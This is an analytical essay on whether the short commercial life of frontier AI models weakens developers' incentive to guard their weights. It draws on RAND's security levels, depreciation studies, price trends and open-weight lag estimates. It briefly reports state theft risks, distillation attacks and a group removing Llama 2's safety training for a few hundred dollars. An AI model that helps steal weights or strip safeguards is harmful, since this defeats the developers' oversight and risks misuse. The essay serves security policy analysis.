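# Does the short commercial life of AI models weaken the incentive to protect their weights?

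## The argument and its premises

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step using enormous amounts of text and other data, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use these closed models only through an online service. Other developers, such as DeepSeek in China, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify.

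The weights of a closed frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time) are an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and security researchers have urged developers to guard them. One reply is that the weights lose their value too quickly to justify heavy protection. A frontier model has a successor within months, the price of a given level of performance keeps falling, and open-weight models reach the same capability soon afterwards. This reply can be used to predict that developers will protect their weights less, or to excuse them for doing so, which is harder to support.

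### What a thief gets, and what stands in the way

The American research organisation RAND examined the problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), drawing on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Training a frontier model takes computing power, data and know-how. RAND cited thousands of years of processor time and a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of this and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of the network that the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Many employees know the architecture, which is small enough to memorise, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves.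 The dollar figures are for models that are now obsolete, but what matters is that weights cost far more to make than to use.

The thief also escapes the developer's control. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors how customers use it and can close their accounts. It can't monitor a stolen copy or cut off the thief's access, and the thief may soon be able to remove the model's refusals. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in a February 2024 talk that his group had removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats stolen closed weights as posing much the same risks as open-weight models, except that closed models are on average more capable and a thief may apply no mitigations.

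The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no documented theft of this kind as of December 2025, although RAND counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no thefts have happened, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected state hackers had already taken weights or other crucial secrets.

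RAND listed 38 ways to obtain model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery. A developer has to defend against all of them, because blocking one leaves the others open. RAND then sorted defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each level should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
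| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A restricted software interface to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, of the kind they can mount over 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
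| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

States sit at the top of the scale partly because they have already paid for their tools, people and infrastructure, so one more operation costs them far less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. They will also spend heavily on a target they care about. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* cites a reported cost of around a billion dollars for Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant. RAND's experts agreed reasonably well about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore best read as a target that experts consider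 plausible but that has no record of success.

### The argument, step by step

Set out in full, the argument from short commercial life runs as follows.

1. A set of weights loses its commercial value within months, because successors replace the model, prices fall and open-weight rivals catch up.
2. A developer spends on protecting weights in proportion to what it would itself lose if someone stole them.
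3. Security that would stop a determined state is slow to build and costly.

Therefore developers will spend less on protecting weights than such security needs.

Premise 1 is about commercial depreciation, the fall over time in the profit a developer can still expect from being the only holder of a set of weights. A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the developer can go on selling but stands to lose its exclusive position. If a free model of equal ability is coming soon, the developer was about to lose that position anyway. How much a theft reduces its expected profit therefore depends on the open-weight lag, meaning how many months earlier closed models reached the capability that the best open-weight model has now. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lag at about six months.

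Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, looks at the same fact from the thief's side. Another government might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He also doubts that a state like Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. He still sees reasons to steal, above all where the model is unreleased and could speed up the thief's own AI research. Banerjee calls the post hastily written, and it contains no data, but the reasoning seems sound as far as it goes.

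*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the stakes far higher, warning that theft could endanger a developer's business and wipe out potentially years of technological advantage. Part of the gap between months and years probably comes from measuring different things, since a country may need years to build what a company can sell at a premium for only a few months. But the agenda gives no measurement to support "years", and it makes the claim while arguing for new hardware to protect weights.

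A model can also lose value while its weights remain secure, because other developers can copy some of its abilities through distillation. They train their own model on its outputs, which requires only access to the service. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three American agencies named six China-based firms that had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. If distillation works well, it makes models depreciate faster and reduces the need to steal weights. Brundage, writing soon after the release of GPT-4.5, thought people overrated distillation. He argued that even if DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's o1 to make R1, which he had not seen anyone prove, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

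Premise 2 will sound like common sense to an economist, and security specialists say much the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 study, argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a breach could cause. Nevo gives the example of a foreign power that plants a hidden backdoor in a model for use in wartime, which leaves the company's peacetime profits unchanged. Brundage points out that the public may never learn of a hack, in which case the company suffers no direct loss. Given these points and Banerjee's doubts about resale, the developer's private stake looks small from the start. A spy agency that steals a model on launch day, tells nobody and never competes for a customer may cost the developer very little, however fast or slowly the model depreciates.

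Taken strictly, though, premise 2 is false, because developers also answer to people other than their shareholders. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk to protect those models from unauthorised access, release and theft. Companies have also written their own policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties security to what a model could help someone do, without reference to what the model earns. It recommends roughly SL4 protection for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design novel biological weapons.

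But that recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It argues that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of the policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not implement the required protections in time. A weaker form of premise 2 therefore still holds: law and conscience lead developers to spend more on protection than their own losses would justify, but competition limits how much more.

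Premise 3 has changed more than the others since 2024, when RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Ladish, citing RAND's interim work, said it might take five years of research and development. He also suggested, stressing that this was a guess, that the whole effort might take a third of an AI company's budget. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and require the involvement of several government agencies.

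Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. In August, RAND concluded in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) that builders could construct SL5 facilities today with proven technology. These facilities would only run models that have already been trained, with limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted entry. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An ordinary AI company, which constantly retrains its models and serves the public over the internet, would struggle to work inside one.

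Security takes money, but Brundage thinks its bigger drawback is that it slows everyone down, since fewer researchers can touch the model and fewer people see any given problem. A company that leads its nearest rival by a few months could not accept a measure that halved the speed of its research. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, adds that government clearances take too long for the industry, that many key engineers are not US citizens, and that few of them would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. Long build times also weaken the case for spending on security. If a protective measure takes three years to build, most of the models on sale when work begins will have no commercial value left when it ends.

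The conclusion has considerable support, and it would have nearly as much without premise 1. Nevo and Ladish both predict too little security without mentioning how quickly models lose their value. They rely instead on the harm that falls on outsiders and on a race in which the company that spends most on security falls behind. Ladish calls this a "tragedy of the commons". Commercial depreciation weakens an already weak incentive, but the argument alone can't show by how much.

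Estimates of actual security don't settle the question either. Ladish placed most leading developers between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Both estimates were informed guesses. We would expect low security if short commercial life weakened the incentive to protect weights, but also if the work were simply hard and the companies had started late.

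### Why the prediction does not justify low spending

Suppose the prediction is right and developers do spend little. It doesn't follow that they are right to. For that, the argument needs another premise:

4. Weights with little market value can do little harm.

A model's market value reflects what customers will pay the developer, but the harm from its misuse falls mostly on people who are not party to the sale. If a company releases a better model and nearly all its customers switch, the old weights lose most of their commercial value overnight, but they can help a thief write malicious software just as well as before.

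Premise 4 plainly holds in one situation, when a developer has already published its weights. RAND notes that guarding particular copies then has no value. This is because theft would add no marginal risk, meaning no harm beyond what people could already do with what is available. Most frontier weights fall between that case and one where nothing comparable is freely available. Anthropic's policy distinguishes marginal from absolute risk for a related reason. It requires the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds relatively little risk given other developers' models.

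A person can accept the prediction and reject the justification, as Ladish does. He grants that companies have real incentives to protect their weights, because the weights are extremely valuable property and most employees don't want bad things to happen. He thinks those incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4. He doesn't think they are enough to reach SL5, the level he believes the world needs, so he wants governments to step in.

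The security engineer Alec Muffett comes closest to defending the justification, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*. RAND had written that protecting frontier models would become more important as they grew more capable. Muffett answers that it will become less important, and his main comparison is with the source code of Unix, AT&T's operating system. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T supplied it under severe legal restrictions, but people largely ignored these and passed copies around. This went on from about 1975 until about 1995, when Linux became a credible free replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out or retreated into niches.

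Muffett thinks AI is going the same way, but faster. By his account, people were running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs for fun less than two years after the first leak of a major company's model. He considers RAND's recommendations adequate for protecting an HR database but "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights. He argues that companies should give their work away and stay ahead by innovating.

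This is decent evidence for premise 1, though by Muffett's own dates AT&T's leaky secret kept some of its value for twenty years. It gives very little support to premise 4, because a student with a bootleg copy of Unix threatened AT&T's licence income but didn't endanger anyone's life. Muffett also lists the failed attempts to control cryptography, which would be a closer parallel because governments restricted it on security grounds, but he doesn't develop the comparison. The essay is about how to keep a technological lead, so someone worried about misuse could accept all of its history and still want the weights protected.

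Brundage concedes to this side that leads last only months and that some weights aren't worth guarding, and he suspects that most algorithmic secrets aren't worth what it would take to keep them. He still holds that some weights will always be worth protecting very well, because they cost billions to produce, or because a developer trained them on sensitive data or uses them for sensitive work. He treats whether a given model deserves protection as a separate question from whether anyone should develop the means to protect the ones that do.

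Brundage also thinks weights are easier to guard than most secrets. The files run to terabytes, and hardly anyone who uses a model needs direct access to them, so a data centre can send out answers while limiting all other outbound data. He aims to make stealing a model cost much more than re-creating it. Depreciation helps a little, because as a model becomes cheaper to re-create, less protection is needed to deter a thief who only wants its capability. Brundage claims only that some weights are worth protecting some of the time. This is enough to rebut the view that protection is pointless, but it leaves open how many models justify the expense.

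Thiergart gives a reason for strong security that would hold even if stolen weights were worthless. If Chinese developers caught up and published their models, the United States and China would each have more to gain from sabotaging the other's systems, particularly once AI does much of the research on new AI. Many of the defenses against theft would also prevent sabotage.

The remaining questions are mostly about measurement. The first is how fast the value of being a model's only holder depreciates, and how much of that fall comes from open-weight rivals rather than from the developer's own next release. The second is whether a developer deciding what to spend on security counts as its loss the profit left in one model or in every model that the same security will later protect. The third concerns the cost of state-proof security: whether protection that takes years to build can arrive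 in time to be useful, and how long it would then have to hold. The fourth is what harm a hostile state or a small group could do with an unguarded copy of last year's best model that they could not do with one they can download for free.

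## How fast a model loses its commercial value

The argument from short commercial life depends on how quickly exclusive access to a model's weights loses its value. Let E be the profit a developer can still expect from a model if nobody else gets the weights, and let P be the profit it could expect if the weights became public today. The value of exclusivity is V = E − P, and commercial depreciation is the fall in V over time.

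The theft of this one model could cost the developer at most roughly V in lost sales. That loss would range from nothing, if the thief kept the model secret, to all of V, if the thief gave it to everyone.

Nobody can observe V, because P describes something that hasn't happened. Researchers can observe revenue, which is evidence about E, but it overstates V because a developer whose weights leaked would keep some customers who like its service or don't want to switch. Revenue probably also understates how fast V falls. Once a free model of equal ability exists, exclusivity is worth almost nothing, even if loyal customers go on paying for another year.

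### What it is easily confused with

Accounting depreciation spreads a past cost over an assumed number of years. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that US national accountants assume software lasts three to five years, so they write off 33 to 55 percent of its value a year. Nobody designed these conventions for trained models, and a company could keep a model on its books for years after its last customer stopped using it.

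Zhang and colleagues find that models lose value about ten times as fast as companies write off the servers that run them. A model can lose all its customers while the chips that trained it go on running its successors. Investors also disagree about how fast the chips age. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $650 billion for the industry's capital spending in 2026 and noted that the big cloud companies write off their AI hardware over five or six years, against 40 to 45 years for steel mills and railway tracks. Critics think even five years is too long, and Fortune (2025) linked a fall in AI shares partly to this worry, which the investor Michael Burry had helped to spread.

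The cost of training an equally capable model also falls as researchers find better methods. This replacement cost differs from V, which is what the developer can still earn by being the only one to have the weights. The two tend to move together, because cheap imitation brings in competitors. But a model can lose its customers to a better one before anybody can reproduce it cheaply, and a model that is cheap to reproduce keeps its value as long as nobody does so. Replacement cost matters more to the thief, who compares it with the cost of stealing.

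Finally, a model's capability doesn't decline with age. A model from 2024 answers a question today as well as it did on the day of its release. Its earnings fall because customers have something better to buy.

### Private earnings and the productivity of knowledge

Economists drew this distinction long before language models existed, when they tried to work out how quickly research loses its value. In *The Rate of Obsolescence of Knowledge*, Pakes and Schankerman separated the decay in a machine's physical productivity from the decay in the revenue an innovator can collect from new knowledge. An old lathe earns less partly because it cuts worse, whereas a patented process that works as well in its tenth year as in its first may earn less because rivals have invented alternatives. They argued that valuing a firm's stock of marketable knowledge requires knowing the rate at which revenue decays.

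They estimated that rate from patent renewals. Owners must pay a fee to keep a patent in force and will let it lapse once the fee exceeds what the patent is likely to earn, so the pattern of lapses shows how fast earnings decline. The results were consistent with evidence that firms had provided.

Zvi Griliches, in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth* (1979), treated the stock of research capital as one of the two things in this field that are very difficult to measure. He tied it to spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to others. Because of spillovers, a discovery can become more useful as it spreads to more people, while earning its discoverer less.

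In *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, Hall points out that the private value of R&D decays faster when competition is stronger, and criticizes most earlier studies for using a constant rate, usually 15 percent a year. Caballero and Jaffe estimated separate rates for creative destruction, in which new products take profits from old ones, and for technological obsolescence, in which old ideas become less useful for producing new ones. They put creative destruction at 2 to 7 percent a year in the 1970s, with some sectors as high as 25 percent. Technological obsolescence rose over the twentieth century from about 3 percent a year to about 12 percent in 1990.

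Premise 1 of the argument is about private earnings. Evidence that models lose commercial value quickly therefore does not support the claim that a model without market value is also harmless, because that claim is about what people can do with the knowledge.

### How long models stay in front

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and GPT-5.2 four months later, on December 11. By the end of March 2026, the price records in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) extended to GPT-5.4-pro. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, Opus 4.8 in late May and the more capable Claude Fable 5 on June 9.

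Rivals release competing models just as quickly. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Opus 4.6, and that many people on social media called it a cut-price Opus. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told the magazine that companies now release variants every week or two by giving an existing model further training or more time to reason. Longpre compared these variants to software patches.

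Zhang and colleagues measured how many customers leave older models, which release dates alone don't show. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company and can switch models by changing one line of text. The study covers February 2024 to October 2026 and treats each *version*, meaning one fixed set of weights with one release date, as a separate asset.

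Zhang and colleagues tracked the share of the marketplace's revenue earned by each of 62 frontier versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they appeared. They measured from four weeks after launch, to give customers time to adopt the model. The median version lost half its share within the next twelve weeks and three quarters of it within twenty weeks. After a year it had lost about 96 percent.

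Price cuts elsewhere explain almost none of this. The old versions' own list prices rarely changed either, so customers were simply moving to better models. Zhang and colleagues capture the process in a formula:

rate of decline = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is how strongly customers respond to differences in capability, s is the version's own market share, and g is how fast the frontier improves. With capability measured in standard deviations across models, the estimates are 2.74 for θ and 1.03 a year for g, and s averages 1.6 percent. With these values, the natural logarithm of the share falls by 2.78 a year, which means the share itself falls by about 94 percent. A separate calculation based on where the customers went, which uses neither θ nor g, gives a fall of about 92 percent.

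The formula implies that a model loses value fastest where customers care most about capability, and the data mostly fit this. A frontier version's share of programming work halves in nine weeks, while its share of role-play takes about seven months to halve. Although the formula also predicts a decline in its share of translation work, the study found none over the first year, probably because translation customers were still adopting the models for most of that time.

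Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the share that the median version lost. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with one company when they switch. These figures rest on the assumption that models at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices keep a constant appeal. With a 52-week cut-off, rivals' part drops to 53 percent, but hardly any models in the early data are old enough to serve as the baseline. Rivals include both closed and open-weight developers, so we can't tell from the four-fifths figure how much of the loss comes from open-weight models.

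Sometimes a developer's own new release quickly reduces the commercial value of its previous model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's launch. OpenAI has repeatedly undercut its own prices. Du lists GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo at $10 that November, GPT-4o at $5 in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. When customers move to a successor, the old weights lose their value but the developer keeps the customers. A developer that expects this has reason to shift its concern from the old weights to the new ones.

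The 96 percent figure measures share of a growing market, so it doesn't show how much a version's revenue fell. Total spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than it had a month after launch. But OpenRouter grew faster than the leading developers. Using OpenAI's and Anthropic's overall revenue growth instead of OpenRouter's, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a version's revenue fell 67 to 78 percent in the first year. At a steady rate, revenue would halve every five and a half to seven and a half months.

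Zhang and colleagues prefer to measure the loss by share, which is right for national accounts. But a developer deciding what to spend on security cares about dollars, so 67 to 78 percent is the better figure here. That rate of loss is still much higher than the 15 percent that economists used to assume for research.

OpenRouter's customers are the ones who can switch models most easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data and probably migrate more slowly. Users of a developer's own consumer apps may migrate faster, since the developer usually switches everyone to the new model on release day.

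Retirement dates overstate how long a model keeps its commercial value. Across 141 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, the median time from release to shutdown was 16 months. OpenAI had the longest median, at 18 months, and Google the shortest, at 10. Developers typically announced the final date 11 months after release, and by then a model had 2.5 percent of its peak share left and had earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on the marketplace. After that, the developer keeps the model available mostly to spare a few remaining customers the trouble of moving, and it still has to protect weights that bring in very little revenue.

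### The "fastest depreciating asset"

People in the industry were calling AI models the fastest-depreciating asset in history before anyone had measured the rate. That is an exaggeration, since a daily newspaper loses its value faster. The remark goes back to David Ha, a co-founder of the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The version that circulated in 2026 comes from the venture capitalist Jeremy Levine, in a one-minute clip from a podcast, Newcomer's *The Fastest Depreciating Asset in History, Is Also the Most Valuable?* (2026). Levine's main point, however, was that Anthropic and the other leading AI companies might still end up among the world's most valuable.

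Developing a model produces two assets, the version itself and a capability that the developer carries into later versions, made up of data, methods, infrastructure and pretrained bases. In their marketplace study, Zhang and colleagues estimated how fast this capability loses value by measuring how quickly a developer's lead shrank after a release put it ahead of its leading rivals. The lead shrank at a rate equivalent to losing 39 to 50 percent a year. The extra revenue that the developer gained showed no measurable decay within a year, because later versions kept earning it.

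A pretrained base is the set of weights produced by the first and most expensive stage of training, before the developer adapts the model for customers. Developers often build several versions on one base, so the base could go on earning money through other versions after one has lost its customers. Premise 1 is therefore true of a finished version on sale but less true of its base. Nobody has measured depreciation for bases separately. If bases depreciate much more slowly than versions, the short commercial life of versions gives developers little reason to protect their bases, the weights they most depend on, less carefully.

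### Whether a model earns back its cost

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the finances of GPT-5 from what OpenAI earned and spent in the four months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI publishes no accounts for individual models, so the figures cover everything it sold in that period, including older models such as GPT-4o. The estimates are based on press reports and company statements.

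| August to December 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing power to serve paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Staff costs not related to research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |

After paying for computing, OpenAI had about $2 billion left, a gross margin of around 30 percent. It roughly broke even after its other costs, excluding research and development and the 20 percent or so of revenue that it reportedly pays Microsoft under a deal.

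Sevilla and colleagues then estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months between the release of o3, GPT-5's predecessor, and the launch of GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore earned back about 40 cents of each dollar of that spending while it was OpenAI's leading model. They attribute its short time in that position to competition, noting that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within three months. They compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", whose owners must extract the value before something better arrives.

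It isn't obvious which costs belong to GPT-5. Some of the $5 billion went to failed experiments or to methods that OpenAI would reuse in later models, but the estimate leaves out work on earlier reasoning models, such as o1, that contributed to GPT-5. When Sevilla and colleagues extended the calculation to include GPT-5.2's first three months, they got about $4 billion of gross profit against more than $7 billion of development costs. They thought three more months of sales might cover the difference.

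Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more optimistic. According to Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, he argues that a company can lose money even when its models are profitable, because each new generation costs so much more than the last. If a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion while the company spends $5 billion training its successor, the company reports a loss of $3 billion. Amodei's example assumes that each model earns twice its training cost. Dubach points out that open rivals threaten this by shortening the time in which a model can sell at a premium.

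The disagreement is partly about definitions. Amodei's example counts the cost of training, whereas Sevilla and colleagues count all research and development, which costs much more. GPT-5 could have earned enough to cover its final training run but not the research behind it.

Zhang and colleagues use the decay curve to estimate that a frontier version's lifetime revenue equals only about six to eight months of sales at the pace it reaches a month after launch. With a gross margin of 60 percent, the annual pace at that point has to be 2.6 to 3.1 times the development cost for the model to pay for itself. With the 30 percent margin that Sevilla and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, it has to be five to six times the cost, so a $1 billion training run would need sales at an annual pace of $5 billion to $6 billion a month after launch. Companies keep investing because they expect the series of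 models as a whole to be profitable.

Whether GPT-5 made a profit over its lifetime hardly affects the incentive to protect its weights, though. By the time there are weights to steal, the developer has already spent the development money, and a theft can only reduce its future earnings. OpenAI had the same commercial reason to protect $2 billion of gross profit whether GPT-5 had cost $1 billion or $10 billion to develop. Only part of that $2 billion was at stake, since many ChatGPT subscribers would have stayed even if the weights had leaked.

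### What the falling price of inference means

People who think weights soon become worthless often cite the steep fall in inference prices, which are what customers pay to have a model process and produce text. Most of the figures track price at constant performance. A researcher chooses a benchmark (a standard test) and a score on it, finds the cheapest model at each date that scores at least that well, and fits a trend to the logarithm of its price. The slope of that trend gives the yearly rate of decline.

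In early 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a given level of performance had fallen on six benchmarks. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 percent for $0.12 per million tokens. The price fell about 27-fold a year between those two models, compared with 40-fold a year in Epoch AI's fitted trend.

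Across all the benchmarks and scores, the yearly fall in price ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The extreme figures are extrapolated from short periods. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and extending the trend fitted to those months to a full year gives a fall of about 900-fold. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

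*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), by a group at MIT, reported much lower numbers. The group measured the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens each model used. This matters because newer models often reason at length before they answer, so a model can cost less per token but more per task. They then estimated how cost changed over time, controlling for score. Among models with the best combinations of score and cost, the cost of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. The fall was about 31-fold in the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

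Across all models, including those that were never the best deal, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. The MIT results are therefore fairly consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues, who find that the price of a given capability on OpenRouter fell 71 percent a year, or about 3.4-fold, after adjusting for speed and other features.

Du seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the best models. Du sorted about sixty historical prices into three tiers and fitted a trend to each. Economy models halved in price every 1.10 years and mid-tier models every 1.55 years. Flagship models showed almost no trend, with time explaining only about 3 percent of the variation in their logged prices.

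| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest model at a fixed score, per token | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price per token, adjusted for capability, speed and other features | 3.4-fold |
| Du, economy tier | Price of whatever models were then in the tier | 1.9-fold |
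| Du, mid tier | The same | 1.6-fold |
| Du, flagship tier | The same | No clear trend |

These results are compatible because the first three rows track the falling price of a fixed level of capability, while Du's flagship tier tracks the price of the top models on the market, which keep improving. Customers could soon get GPT-4's abilities for a few cents, but they still paid a premium for the best model available. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens, roughly thirty times the price of GPT-4o.

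Du's tiers are also rather unreliable. The flagship tier has only twelve prices and excludes models priced at $5 or less, so a flagship that became cheap would drop out and leave the average high. Du also classifies GPT-4 inconsistently, listing it as a flagship but using its $30 launch price as the starting point of the mid-tier decline. Sorting the models differently could easily have produced a trend for flagships. The general claim that the best model sells for a high price doesn't depend on this calculation, though, and Gundlach and colleagues found something similar. In their data, the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose because people kept choosing larger models that reason for longer.

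An individual model loses its value when customers leave for newer models, while its own price stays about the same. On OpenRouter, the list prices of paid models changed in only 3.5 percent of weeks, and those of heavily used models rose as often as they fell. The price of a given capability falls because new models offer more for the money.

### The owner's margin and the thief's running costs

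Whether a fall in the price of inference makes weights less worth stealing depends on why the price fell. A lower price can make them less worth stealing because the owner can charge less for the model, but some of the changes that lower the price also make the model cheaper for a thief to run.

If competition, including from open-weight models, forces developers to accept thinner margins, the owner earns less on each token and exclusive access to the model loses commercial value, but a stolen copy becomes no cheaper or easier to use. Gundlach and colleagues see signs that margins are shrinking in this way. Prices fell suddenly for closed models with mid-range GPQA scores, but not for comparable open-weight models, whose prices should already be close to the cost of running them.

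Better chips and serving software, by contrast, reduce the cost of running weights that already exist. Competition may force the owner to pass these savings on to customers, while a thief has no customers and keeps the full benefit. Compression is one such improvement. Soon after Z.ai published GLM-5, people had a compressed version that ran offline on local machines, and someone who had stolen a closed model could try the same methods on it.

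Prices also fall because developers train new models that need less computing power to reach the same score. DeepSeek's V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Such models take customers away from older ones, but they don't make the older ones cheaper to run, because a model's design is settled before training.

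The studies give only a rough idea of how much each cause contributed to the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, to exclude changes in profit margins, and then divided by the improvement in hardware prices. About a threefold yearly improvement remained, which they attribute to algorithms. This figure combines better serving software, which a thief could use, with more efficient new models, which would not reduce the cost of running stolen weights. Du attributes almost none of the decline to hardware, but the calculation assigns any unexplained decline to technology, including the part caused by cuts in profit margins. So a thief's cost of running a given set of weights has probably fallen more slowly than the headline prices, perhaps much more slowly.

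Costs per token were fairly low to begin with. RAND's 2024 figure was under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $5 per million. A thief's total cost depends on the task, since a long one can use an enormous number of tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that for some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, cost thousands of dollars at market prices.

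## How far open-weight models are behind

Estimates of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones range from about six weeks to eleven months. Most of the spread comes from differences in what researchers tested and how they measured the lag.

### Looking back and looking forward

The open-weight lag is a backward-looking measure, since it starts from today's best open-weight model. A forward-looking gap starts from today's best closed model and counts the months until an open-weight model matches it. Let C be the highest score any closed model has reached so far, and O the highest score of any open-weight model. Then:

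backward gap = today − the date when C first reached today's O

forward gap = the date when O will first reach today's C − today

If open-weight models matched each advance in closed models four months later, both gaps would be four months. If closed models are improving faster than open-weight ones, the forward gap is longer.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so the lag on release day was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Release-day figures therefore give the lag at its lowest. On December 3 the best closed model,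 Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. No open-weight model had reached that score, so the forward gap was still unknown.

A developer that has just released a model cares about the forward gap, because that is how long it has before a free equivalent appears. This gap can only be forecast. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both gaps when Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The backward gap was an estimated 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3. For the forward gap, scaling01 forecast when Chinese developers, who publish most of the leading open-weight models, would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on April 7. The trend for Chinese models as a group pointed to March 2027, eleven months after the launch. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai individually pointed to late December 2026,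 a little under nine months after the launch.

The two estimates differ so much because Mythos Preview was a large jump. A jump by the leader doesn't affect the backward gap until an open-weight model gets close to its new level.

### General capability

Epoch AI bases its estimates on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability m, the benchmark's difficulty d, and a slope a for how sharply scores rise with capability:

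expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(m − d)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent on that test. Epoch AI fits m, d and a to all the observed scores together, so it can compare models that were given different tests.

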